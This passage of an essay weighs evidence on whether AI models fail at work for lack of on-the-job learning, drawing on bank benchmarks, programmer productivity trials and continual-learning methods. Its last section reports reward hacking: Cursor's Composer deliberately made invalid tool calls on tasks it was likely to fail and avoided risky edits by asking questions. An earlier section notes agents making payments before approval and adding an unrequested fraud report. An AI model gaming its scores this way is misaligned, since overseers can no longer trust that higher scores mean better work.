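He also doubts that Patel's work is typical. He considers Patel an exceptional performer and thinks most hours of white-collar work are far less specific to one person or firm. One of his readers, a software engineer, blamed organizations instead. The engineer was often surprised by how many ordinary businesses can't use a spreadsheet well enough to predict when their warehouse will run out of parts, and saw no reason to expect them to adopt AI any faster.

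All of these explanations fit the anecdotes. To choose between them, we need cases in which one possible cause changes while the others stay the same.

### A simulated bank with and without its documents

The banking tasks in Tablan and colleagues' memory experiment come from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that allows such a comparison. It uses an imaginary bank with 698 documents about its products and internal procedures. AI models wrote most of the text, and people edited it. Because the bank doesn't exist, no model could have learned its rules from the internet before the benchmark came out. The average task requires information from almost 19 documents and between nine and ten actions in the bank's software. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it because of the customer's recent transactions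 and the bank's rules for that card.

Without access to the documents, the agents solved about 2 percent of the tasks on average. That score comes from two of the 97 tasks, which only check that an agent doesn't invent an answer when it has no information. Even very capable models could therefore do essentially none of the bank's work without local knowledge.

When the agents had access to the documents, their success depended on how they received them. In one version, they had to search through the documents as files on a computer. In another, the researchers put exactly the documents each task required into the model's context. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded for some of the models.

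| Model | Agent searches the files | Needed documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | 36.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from having the documents among the two best searchers. We can calculate what share of its failures disappeared:

(39.7 − 24.7) ÷ (100 − 24.7) ≈ 0.20

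Supplying the right information removed about a fifth of its failures. Too little reasoning may explain some of the rest. The two GPT-5.2 rows used the same model and the same supplied documents, but the success rate doubled when the model could reason at length before acting, so information about the bank can't explain the difference.

Unreliability was also part of the problem. With the documents supplied, Claude succeeded in 39.7 percent of individual attempts but solved only 26.8 percent of the tasks on all four attempts. If it had always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others, the two figures would be the same. An employer would notice the inconsistency, because a claims handler who applies a rule correctly three times out of four still needs someone to check every claim.

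The setup also affected scores, though less. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 18 and 20 percent with conventional search tools and almost 25 percent when it could explore the files freely. With the entire collection in the context, about 195,000 tokens, the best models that could hold it all scored only about 12 percent. This weakens the case that long contexts will replace on-the-job learning, at least with the models of early 2026. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested agents on the same tasks with written instructions on how to run a conversation, follow the bank's procedures and look for information. The instructions helped when the agent received the right documents, but every agent did much worse when the search results were poor.

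Missing workplace knowledge may cause more than a fifth of failures, because the documents contain only the bank's written rules. A person who had just read 19 unfamiliar documents would also make mistakes, but after a few months they would know which rules tend to conflict and which customers' claims to check. Reviewers confirmed that the tasks could be completed with the supplied documents alone, but this doesn't show how often a new employee would succeed.

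The memory experiment by Tablan and colleagues somewhat supports this interpretation, since notes on corrections helped agents that could already search the policy documents. But those corrections contained the right actions for tasks that came up again, which is more than general experience of the bank would provide.

The benchmark also leaves out unwritten exceptions like the one for holiday homes, because its designers made sure the documents contained everything an agent needed. Such exceptions got into an older part of the same family of benchmarks by accident. *PolicyBank* (2026) examines tasks that four leading models kept failing and identifies some in which the expected answer contradicted the written policy, so the models were marked wrong for following it. The insurer's system makes the same kind of mistake when it refuses the holiday-home owner. Better reasoning would not prevent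 it, because nothing in the available text shows that the rule has an exception.

### Better scores without more experience

New models do much better than old ones, though none of them has worked at the bank, which suggests that lack of experience there is not the main limit. *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from Sierra, the company that developed the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4 percent when it had to find the documents itself, more than GPT-5.2 scored when it was given the right documents. The share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 9.3 percent for the best model at the benchmark's launch to 20.6 percent.

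Sierra found that GPT-5.5 searched about half as often as GPT-5.2 but chose its searches better. Strong models also searched again when a customer mentioned something new, while weak ones searched once at the start and relied on those results. Some models did everything the customer wanted but spoiled the result by adding something unrequested, such as a fraud report alongside a replacement card.

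The newest scores are higher still. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent set of tests, puts Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3 percent, Grok 4.6 at 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5. These are about twice the best result in the original paper.

Part of the rise may come from changes to the benchmark. According to EvalScope, which provides software for running such tests, a later version fixed more than 75 tasks across the airline, retail and banking sections. Faulty tasks can lower scores considerably, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Artificial Analysis also ran its tests separately from Sierra's, so the difference between 37 and 51 percent is not an exact measure of progress.

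Developers may also have trained newer models on similar customer-service tasks. That gain would still come from training before release, which Patel thought would help little with jobs full of local detail. Here the documents contained the local detail, and a model that was better at finding and applying it needed no earlier experience of the bank. This is the best support for Greenblatt's side of the argument. But the newest models still fail about half the tasks, and nobody has published their results with the needed documents supplied, so we can't repeat the calculation of the missing fifth for them.

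### Mistakes made with the facts at hand

Individual failures show more directly what information an agent had when it went wrong. Shi and colleagues used language models to classify the failures. In about 23 percent, the agent searched inefficiently or made an assumption when it could have asked. In 14.5 percent, it misjudged how several products or policies fit together. In another 4 percent, it believed a customer who said the bank had approved a dispute, even though the system had just shown that the dispute was still under review.

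Agents make similar mistakes in other simulations of office work. In one task from *OfficePrism* (2026), an agent had to check when three employees' contracts expired and report those that expired before a certain date. It found all three dates and recovered when the software rejected one of its entries, but then made a reasoning error and confidently gave a wrong answer. *Bank-World* (2026), which covers 1,600 attempts by four models at tasks in two simulated banks, describes agents that calculated the correct total and then divided it wrongly among the recipients. Others made payments while still waiting for approval.

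More workplace experience would not obviously have prevented these errors, since a new employee should already know how to compare two dates. Some cases are harder to classify. *BankerToolBench* (2026) describes an agent that built a financial model as a spreadsheet but did the calculations elsewhere and pasted in the results. The spreadsheet was useless because its numbers would not change when a banker changed an assumption. Any banker would have told a trainee on the first day to keep the calculations in the spreadsheet, and the trainee would have remembered. But this convention is well documented and common to the whole profession, so a more capable AI model should know it without having worked at a bank.

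In the same benchmark, the most common pattern accounted for 41 percent of the failures that the researchers classified. An agent invented a plausible software command, and when the command failed, the agent removed the symptom rather than the cause and did not check the result. This looks more like carelessness than ignorance of a particular firm.

Simulations probably understate how often AI fails at work because it lacks workplace knowledge. To grade a task automatically, designers have to write down everything that determines the right answer, and they usually give the agent access to it. Failures caused by a lack of unwritten knowledge are therefore rare in benchmarks, even if they are common in offices.

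AI's general ability is also still limited. On leaderboards published by Snorkel AI, the best model passes 38 percent of the long professional tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam, and Claude Opus 5 completes 44 percent of the long computer workflows in OSWorld 2.0. If an insurer's system can't reliably operate the claims software, that is a more urgent problem than its not knowing the unwritten exceptions.

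### Experienced programmers and familiar code

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI in a setting where people had a great deal of local knowledge and the AI had none. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

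The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of almost 40 percent. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are evidently unreliable, which is also a problem for surveys of firms.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Two of these, the programmers' familiarity with their own code and unwritten context about the projects, fit the workplace-knowledge explanation. The other three were the size of the projects, the unreliability of the tools, and the programmers' excessive optimism, which led them to use AI where it didn't help. The researchers did not divide the 19 percent among these causes.

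The trial is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. METR (2026) repeated it with newer tools, starting in August 2025. The ten programmers who came back took 18 percent less time with AI than without it, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. The uncertainty range for the returning group runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

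METR also considers these results unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most, and METR thinks the true gain is likely larger than its estimate.

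If the improvement is real, it counts against the strongest version of Patel's argument. The returning programmers still knew their projects far better than any model did, and no model had been learning on the job in the meantime. Yet AI seems to have gone from hindering them to helping them. This may be because the models improved, because newer tools read more of a project's code before they start, or because the programmers learned how to use AI. The last explanation would support Mowshowitz. But the study measured people working with AI. A programmer can supply missing context and discard bad suggestions, so the tools may be useful long before they could replace the person.

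### Research that the original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent much more independence. They asked an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two research papers that were not yet published. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, separate funds for computing, and free access to the web. The papers' human authors then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

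The two graders clearly rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had no trouble with the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, and people stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request to rewrite the papers more clearly. Both graders were impressed by its review of earlier research and by how smoothly it used hundreds of hours of computing on real experiments, and both noted that its hypotheses resembled their own first approaches to the problem. But the agent dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of its AI budget unspent.

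No manual explains when a finding is good enough to publish, and young researchers learn to judge this by working with experienced ones. But missing workplace knowledge of this kind does not seem to explain the agent's result, because the agent had plenty of advice. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the same objections as the human authors later did. One reviewer pointed out that the traits the agent had chosen to study were "hand-picked," and the human expert made the same complaint. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but it did not redesign the experiments.

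The criticism was already in the agent's records, so more memory would not have solved the problem. The agent failed to distinguish serious objections from minor ones and to act on them. One could call this weak general ability, but it's also a failure to learn from feedback within a single project, which is close to Patel's original complaint.

The evidence covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same failures in a run on one of the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the authors, have argued publicly that AI progress will be slow, but the team has released the reviews and many of its records so that others can judge. Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 specialist collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nearly all who answered were too pessimistic about the engineering and expected the agent to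 get stuck on technical errors.

### What firms report

Companies' own explanations point more strongly to a lack of learning. In *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, Aditya Challapally and colleagues claimed that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. They blamed this mostly on tools that don't retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time. They had interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects.

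The famous 95 percent figure is weak evidence. The researchers surveyed people at industry conferences, who are not a random sample of business leaders. They also counted a tool as successful only if it had a measurable effect on the business within months of a trial, so one that saved everyone an hour a week might have counted as a failure. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it has an interest in concluding that firms need systems with memory.

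It is also hard to identify the cause from the report because managers who say that a tool doesn't learn may not know whether its mistakes came from missing context or poor reasoning. The report also found that employees at over 90 percent of the surveyed companies regularly used personal AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, often while the company's official project was stalled. Those tools knew even less about the company, so their popularity suggests that ease of use and the way firms buy software explain some of the stalled projects.

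Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 used records of business customers' usage rather than a survey. It found that customers provided much longer inputs for complex tasks, and that a 1 percent longer input was associated with an output only about 0.38 percent longer. Anthropic suggested that, at some firms, difficulty collecting the right information might limit advanced uses of AI more than the models' abilities do. If the details needed for a task are spread across several departments, somebody has to gather them before a model can help.

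This finding is consistent with the bank experiment, where agents without documents could do nothing. But it is more about access to information than learning. A firm could solve the problem by organizing its records, even if the model remembered nothing. Output length is also a poor measure of quality, and customers may write longer inputs for complex tasks simply because those tasks involve long documents.

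### How much people gain from time in a job

If time in a job makes people much more productive, a worker who never learned would be at a serious disadvantage. The size of the gain depends on the work. In *Tenure and Output* (2008), Kathryn Shaw and Edward Lazear studied workers who installed car windshields. The workers' output rose steeply during their first eight months on the job, much faster than their pay.

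Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a case closer to the insurer's in *Generative AI at Work*, which covers about 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company. New workers without AI solved roughly two customers' problems an hour, rising to about 2.5 after eight to ten months.

2.0 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8

After whatever initial training the company gave them, new support workers were about 80 percent as productive as they later became. An AI that performed like a new support worker and never improved would still be quite valuable. A lack of job experience could hardly explain why a model fails half of a bank's support tasks, unless the model also lacks knowledge that new workers have when they start.

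Patel's editors and the insurer's experienced reviewers probably gain more than 25 percent from experience, since their work depends more on taste and judgment. Speed is also an incomplete measure of what workers gain from experience. A support worker with a year's experience may solve only a few more problems an hour than a newcomer, but handle the difficult ones that the newcomer has to pass on. The gap between them on those problems is much larger than the average gap.

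Some workers in the study had a tool that suggested replies, using AI trained on the company's past conversations. New workers who used it were solving 2.5 problems an hour after only two months. The tool appears to have passed on some of what good workers knew, including things they may never have written in a manual. This suggests that records can contain more local know-how than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, at least where the work consists of written conversations and the company can see which ones went well.

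### A test on one real job

None of these studies compares the same AI model with and without accumulated experience in a real workplace. An insurer could do this by installing two copies of one model with identical manuals, claims software and instructions, and assigning each incoming claim to one of them at random. The first copy would start every claim with no memory of earlier ones, while the second would keep what it learned from reviewers' corrections over six months. Reviewers would judge the decisions without knowing which copy had made them.

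The comparison would not require many claims. Suppose the first copy decides 80 percent of claims correctly and the copy with experience decides 85 percent correctly. With about 900 claims for each copy, the insurer would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An office that handles a hundred claims a day would have enough claims after 18 working days, so it could compare the copies every month and see whether the gap was growing.

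If Patel is right, the second copy's lead would grow steadily, especially on claims that depend on the office's own practices. If Greenblatt is right about most work, the two copies would perform similarly, and replacing both with a newer model would help more than six months of corrections. The insurer could test this by giving some claims to a newer model with no experience of the office. Testing Mowshowitz's explanation would require another copy, which specialists spend two weeks setting up with examples of past decisions and then leave alone. If all the copies did well but managers still wouldn't let them settle claims, the obstacle would be organizational.

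A small gap between the first two copies could mean either that there is little to learn in the job or that the second copy's method of learning is poor. To find out which, the insurer would have to track newly hired claims handlers over the same six months. If they improved a great deal while the second copy hardly did, the job would contain knowledge that the copy had failed to pick up. The insurer could then repeat the trial with a copy that stored its corrections in its weights instead of in notes.

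## Can a model's weights be updated from live work?

An insurer could already retrain its own copy of an openly available model. In Kongsilp's experiments with small models, each night's training on simulated shopping tasks took one to four minutes on a single graphics card. It is much harder to choose what to train on and to make sure that new training doesn't damage something the model already does well.

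Live work is poor training material. An insurance claim can't be repeated the way a practice programming task can, so nobody can see how a different decision would have turned out. The feedback can also be unreliable, because a reviewer might correct the decision, approve it without reading closely, or say nothing. The mix of work is uneven too. After a storm, the system might handle only roof claims for two weeks, and training on those could make it worse at claims for burst pipes.

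### Why training on transcripts teaches recall

The simplest method would be to save the day's conversations and train the model to predict every word in them, as in pretraining. In his June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel argues that this is the wrong target, because nobody gets better at a job by memorizing what everyone said each day. The transcript of the holiday-home claim might run to two thousand words, and only a dozen of them state the exception. A model trained on all of it would mostly learn to reproduce the greeting, the claimant's address and its own mistaken recommendation.

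In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to predict the text of Wikipedia articles it had never seen about natural disasters in 2025. It then answered only 9 percent of questions about the articles completely correctly, and did no better on indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year. When the researchers trained it on questions and answers about the same articles, which were closer to the way people would use the facts, it got 80 percent right on both kinds.

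Somebody has to write the questions, though, and Shenfeld and colleagues needed about five times as much text as the articles contained. Training a model to imitate examples, called supervised fine-tuning, can also weaken skills that the examples leave out. The same team took a model that reasons at length before answering and trained it on medical questions paired only with final answers. Its accuracy fell from 31.2 to 23.5 percent, and its responses became almost a third shorter. Training on an insurer's files would carry the same risk, since they usually record the decision but not the reasoning.

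### Protecting old abilities

A network forgets because it uses the same weights for many tasks. A change that helps with holiday homes may also alter how the model reads dates or writes letters. One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training to preserve earlier skills. An insurer that starts from someone else's model won't have most of the original training text, so it has to replay its own past cases or have the model generate examples.

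Another remedy is to estimate which weights earlier tasks depended on most and make those harder to change. IBM gives the example of elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. A third approach adds capacity for new skills.

LoRA updates a model's weights by training a much smaller set of numbers. A large model stores its weights in big tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA trains two narrow tables, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original.

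(4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096) ÷ (4,096 × 4,096) ≈ 0.4 percent

The insurer would train only 0.4 percent as many numbers, and it could remove them to get the original model back. Kongsilp cites research that found LoRA learns less than full retraining but also forgets less. Lessons in the added tables can still overwrite one another, and every lesson can affect the model's behavior while the tables are in use.

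Kongsilp tested whether a better arrangement of these tables would stop his shopping models from getting worse. In one version, training slowed every four days. In two others, the model got new tables every two days and the old ones stopped changing. All the versions, including ordinary LoRA, scored between 46 and 53 out of 100 after one week and between 26 and 38 after two. He suspects the lessons were the problem, because the models chose them themselves.

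Sutton is more optimistic. According to Sequoia Capital, he thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and his colleagues developed. During training, it keeps resetting a small share of the neurons that contribute least to the network's output. They designed it mainly for a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Resetting might also reduce forgetting if the network stores new lessons in the fresh neurons instead of the ones that old skills depend on, but it does not by itself protect those skills.

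Google's Nested Learning goes further by changing the network's design. According to IBM, it treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones pick up stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. The claims system might adapt to an unusual file within minutes and to an office's habits over weeks, while keeping its ability to use English throughout.

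Google built a prototype called Hope, which predicted text better than a standard model of the kind behind today's chatbots and did well at finding facts hidden in long documents. These tests don't show whether it could learn a job over several months. IBM's Gabe Goodhart said the results don't solve the problem of forgetting, though he thought spreading updates over different timescales could reduce it.

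### Training on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, one by Shenfeld with other co-authors and one by Howard Chen and colleagues, which found that models forget much less with on-policy training, meaning training on text they have just produced themselves.

The likely reason is that training on someone else's example pushes the model toward unfamiliar wording throughout, including many choices that have nothing to do with the lesson. Training on its own attempts only makes the model more or less likely to do things it already does. Shenfeld and colleagues cite evidence that models forget less when their behavior stays closer to the original. Patel likewise thinks reinforcement learning may benefit from extracting little information from each attempt, since it changes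 the model no more than it has to.

But reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Many methods also compare several attempts at the same task with their average. The insurer has no automatic way to score how a claim was handled, and it has only one real decision for each claim.

### Self-distillation step by step

On-policy self-distillation tries to keep the benefits of on-policy training without a score. Its central idea, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model can sometimes judge text better than it could have written it unaided, especially if it has extra information.

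Suppose a reviewer explains the holiday-home rule to the claims system one afternoon, and the insurer wants the system to follow it the next day, when the system can no longer see the conversation. The training software gives the model, called the student, a claim without the conversation, and the student writes a decision. The teacher is a copy of the model that also sees the conversation.

The teacher doesn't write a better decision. As *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) explains, the software runs the student's own text through both versions. At each token it records what each version would have considered likely to come next. Wherever the conversation makes a difference, the two sets of probabilities differ, and the software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. In a common version of the method, it minimizes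 this loss:

loss = Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) × ln(*p*ₜ(*v*) ÷ *q*ₜ(*v*))

Here *t* runs through the positions in the student's text, and *v* runs through every token that could appear at each position. The student's probability for a token is *p*, the teacher's is *q*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* and *q* are equal for every token at every position.

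Imagine that the student writes two tokens, "Decision" and "refuse." Both versions are certain that the text should start with "Decision," so that position adds nothing to the loss. At the next position there are three options:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| pay | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| ask | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The loss at this position is:

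0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.10) + 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.36 − 0.28 + 0 = 1.08

The last column shows the result of one training step with a step size of 0.5, assuming the software can adjust the model's scores for these three tokens directly. The student is still more likely to refuse than to pay, but the loss has dropped to about 0.77, and further steps would reduce it more. In reality the software changes the weights, so the step also affects how the model handles other claims.

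That side effect is necessary because the next holiday home will have a different address and a different leak, but it could also teach the model to pay late claims in general. The insurer could guard against this by including ordinary late claims in the training. The teacher, having read the reviewer's explanation, would still refuse those claims, so the loss would rise if the student started paying them. One explanation could therefore be used to train the model on a whole month of recorded claims.

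The method also gives much more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning usually does. Self-distillation compares student and teacher at every token, whereas a single verdict on a long decision letter doesn't identify which sentence was wrong.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested a close variant of this procedure, in which the teacher was given a worked example for each task, and found that swapping *p* and *q* in the formula worked better in practice. The trained model answered 89 percent of the questions about the 2025 disasters completely correctly, and 98 percent of the indirect questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 80 percent on both. A model given the correct article scored 91 and 100 percent. Training therefore worked almost as well as giving the model the right document, so an insurer with a well-organized file of written rules might gain little from it.

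The results for skills were more favorable to changing the weights. The researchers trained one model on science questions, then software tools, then medical questions. The model kept each skill while learning the next when they used self-distillation, but its performance on earlier skills soon dropped when they used supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long, and the model still lost some of its old abilities.

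Cursor, the code editor company, has used the same idea in a commercial product. When Cursor trained its programming model Composer 2.5, it found places where the model had made a mistake, such as a bad tool call, and inserted a short hint about how to do better. The model with the hint then acted as the teacher for the model without it.

### How self-distillation goes wrong

The student's text can go wrong so early that the teacher's advice on the rest is useless. If the student begins by writing that the policy expired last year, the teacher can only judge how to continue a letter with a false premise. Patel mentions this problem in a footnote to his Dwarkesh Podcast essay and thinks it could be fixed by Trajectory-Refined Distillation, in which the teacher rewrites everything from the error onward. But the student then trains partly on text it didn't write, which may bring back some of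 the forgetting that on-policy training avoids.

A more serious danger is that the teacher has learned something false. Suppose the reviewer was tired and wrongly said that the office pays all late claims under $500. The teacher would treat this as true, the student would move toward the teacher, and the loss would fall just as it did in the example. The insurer couldn't detect the error from the loss, which measures only whether the teacher and student agree. According to *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), the information given to the teacher affects both the size and the direction of each update, and a larger disagreement with the student doesn't mean that the update is more useful.

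*iSDFT* (2026) describes the ordinary method as treating the teacher's answer at each token as the whole solution, when it might only point in a good direction. This makes the model learn new things as readily as possible, but also makes it less stable.

Extra information can also make a teacher too confident. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way wrote fewer phrases that express doubt, check a result or go back to correct a mistake. The teacher has already seen the solution, so it presumably expresses little doubt, and the student may copy this confidence without having seen the solution itself. In a milder version of this problem, some of Shenfeld's models began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

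The method also depends on how well the model learns in context. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but did four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. The most capable general-purpose models are far larger, so they might gain more. But if Byrnes is right that a model can't form certain new concepts from its context, the teacher won't have those concepts either. Self-distillation could make the written holiday-home rule permanent, but it offers no obvious way to teach a model to judge whether a late claim looks honest.

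### Learning from thousands of small games

Each of Shenfeld's tasks came with a good example, but in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave small models only the kind of text a user's computer would return during normal work. The models played two puzzle games: Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid of nine squares without falling into either of two holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target. The researchers removed the rules, so the models had to work them out from feedback, such as a message that they had hit a wall.

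After a set of games, the model read its own transcripts and wrote down general lessons about the rules and good strategies. The researchers then used self-distillation to train these lessons into the weights. The student chose a move from a recorded game position, and the teacher, which could see the lessons, judged that choice. The updated model then played new games, and the cycle repeated.

This procedure partly overcomes the lack of second attempts, because the student only has to choose a move from a recorded position and never has to continue the old game. Similarly, a claims system could decide again on last week's file without sending the customer another letter. The procedure also doesn't require anyone to score the games.

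The table shows the percentage of games that the models won on new maps in two comparisons from this study.

| Model and source of lessons | No experience | Experience in context | Experience in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban, raw transcripts | 7.5 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban, written lessons | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake, a larger model's lessons | 7.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
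| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake, its own lessons | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |

The model learned almost nothing from training on raw transcripts, even though the researchers used self-distillation rather than word-for-word prediction. It had to work out what mattered before it could learn from its experience. The student can also sometimes outperform its teacher, since the model did better after training on written lessons than it had with those lessons in its context.

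The smaller model gained more from its own lessons than from a larger model's. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's lessons may involve strategies that the smaller one can't carry out. In the simulated bank, by contrast, Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own, but following a note about which bank card to offer doesn't take that kind of skill.

The models kept improving over two or three rounds. In Frozen Lake, the smaller model also used about 30 percent fewer words per turn by the third round, and its ability to follow unrelated instructions stayed close to its original level. It lost some of that ability when the researchers trained it on the teacher's text instead of its own text.

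But the best win rate in the table is only 31 percent, on a grid of nine squares. Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 games, all with the same rules. An office that handles a hundred claims a day would need 13 working days to collect 1,280, and those would include burst pipes, storms and thefts, each with its own exceptions. The games also returned an accurate message after every move, which customers and reviewers don't provide.

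### Who decides what the model should learn?

Kongsilp studied the effect of less reliable feedback. He ran 127 simulated deployments, lasting between two weeks and a year, of models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. In the shopping experiments, a model handled 30 new requests each day, and a judge chose which attempts to use for that night's training.

He first varied only the judge. The table gives the average score out of 100, after 14 days, on requests the models had never practiced.

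| Who judged the attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model, after hearing the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| Nobody, so no learning | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first, averaging 55 points after a week, but all of them then declined. When Kongsilp let five models run for a simulated year with self-judgment and users' comments, they reached about 52 points on day 6 and finished the year at 5. The model that learned from true outcomes was still at 61.

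Even in that successful case, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. Before training, they bought something in only 19 percent of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they bought something in 99 percent of the tasks, but the average quality of their purchases had not improved.

Kongsilp then replaced the simple simulated user with a more humanlike one that was sometimes polite about failures. A separate model classified the user's reactions to select which attempts to learn from. On the first night, in three of five lives, it misclassified between one and three friendly goodbyes as satisfaction, and the models in those three lives stopped buying things and never recovered.

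An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread only 1 percent of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8 percent. After two weeks, four of the five models that used it scored between 53 and 60, close to the scores of models given true outcomes. By day 60, they had dropped to between 9 and 22. Nearly all their lessons were correct, but they received only about two a day, while the models given true outcomes received more than 20. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage caused the decline, because he hasn't tested a model on just two correct lessons a day.

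In the customer-service experiments, customers' thanks were a poor sign of whether the models had done the job. The larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 percent over 30 days. It also fell, from 23 to 13 percent, when the model learned only from tasks it had really completed. About three quarters of those tasks were airline bookings, the easiest work for these models. Their success rate on bookings rose from 28 to 35 percent, but on phone support, which they never practiced, it dropped from 32 to 10 percent. Two weeks of storm claims could have a similar effect at the insurer.

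A much larger model might judge its work better and be harmed less by each bad lesson. The users were all simulated, most comparisons involved only three to five lives, and the models that learned from true outcomes were also trained slightly differently. Still, the experiments point to a danger for any office that wants to retrain its model overnight. The insurer's reviewers can see the whole file, but a reviewer who approves forty decisions in a morning without opening the files gives the system the same false praise as a polite shopper.

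### What Cursor learns from live use

Cursor has shown that a company can update the weights of a deployed model several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Cursor trains the model with reinforcement learning on these reactions. In a simplified version of its scoring system, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average score for showing a suggestion is:

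0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. After each change to the weights, Cursor has to spend between an hour and a half and two hours releasing the new version and collecting fresh reactions before the next update. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

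This is learning from live work, but it is very different from learning each user's job. Every request helps train the same skill, with the same score. If requests arrive evenly over the day, Cursor gets at least 25 million of them between updates. At a hundred claims a day, the insurer would need about 16,000 years to match one day of Cursor's requests. Patel points out that companies have not yet shown that a model can learn different things for different users this way, because one user produces enough material to teach a person but not to retrain a model.

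Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' reactions into scores, updates all the model's weights and tests the result before releasing it. In a trial, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest for so much data, partly because users' reactions are a noisy measure of quality.

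Composer also learned to raise its scores without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught both problems and changed the scoring. If an insurer scored its system by how rarely reviewers overruled it, the system might similarly learn to refer every difficult claim to the reviewers.

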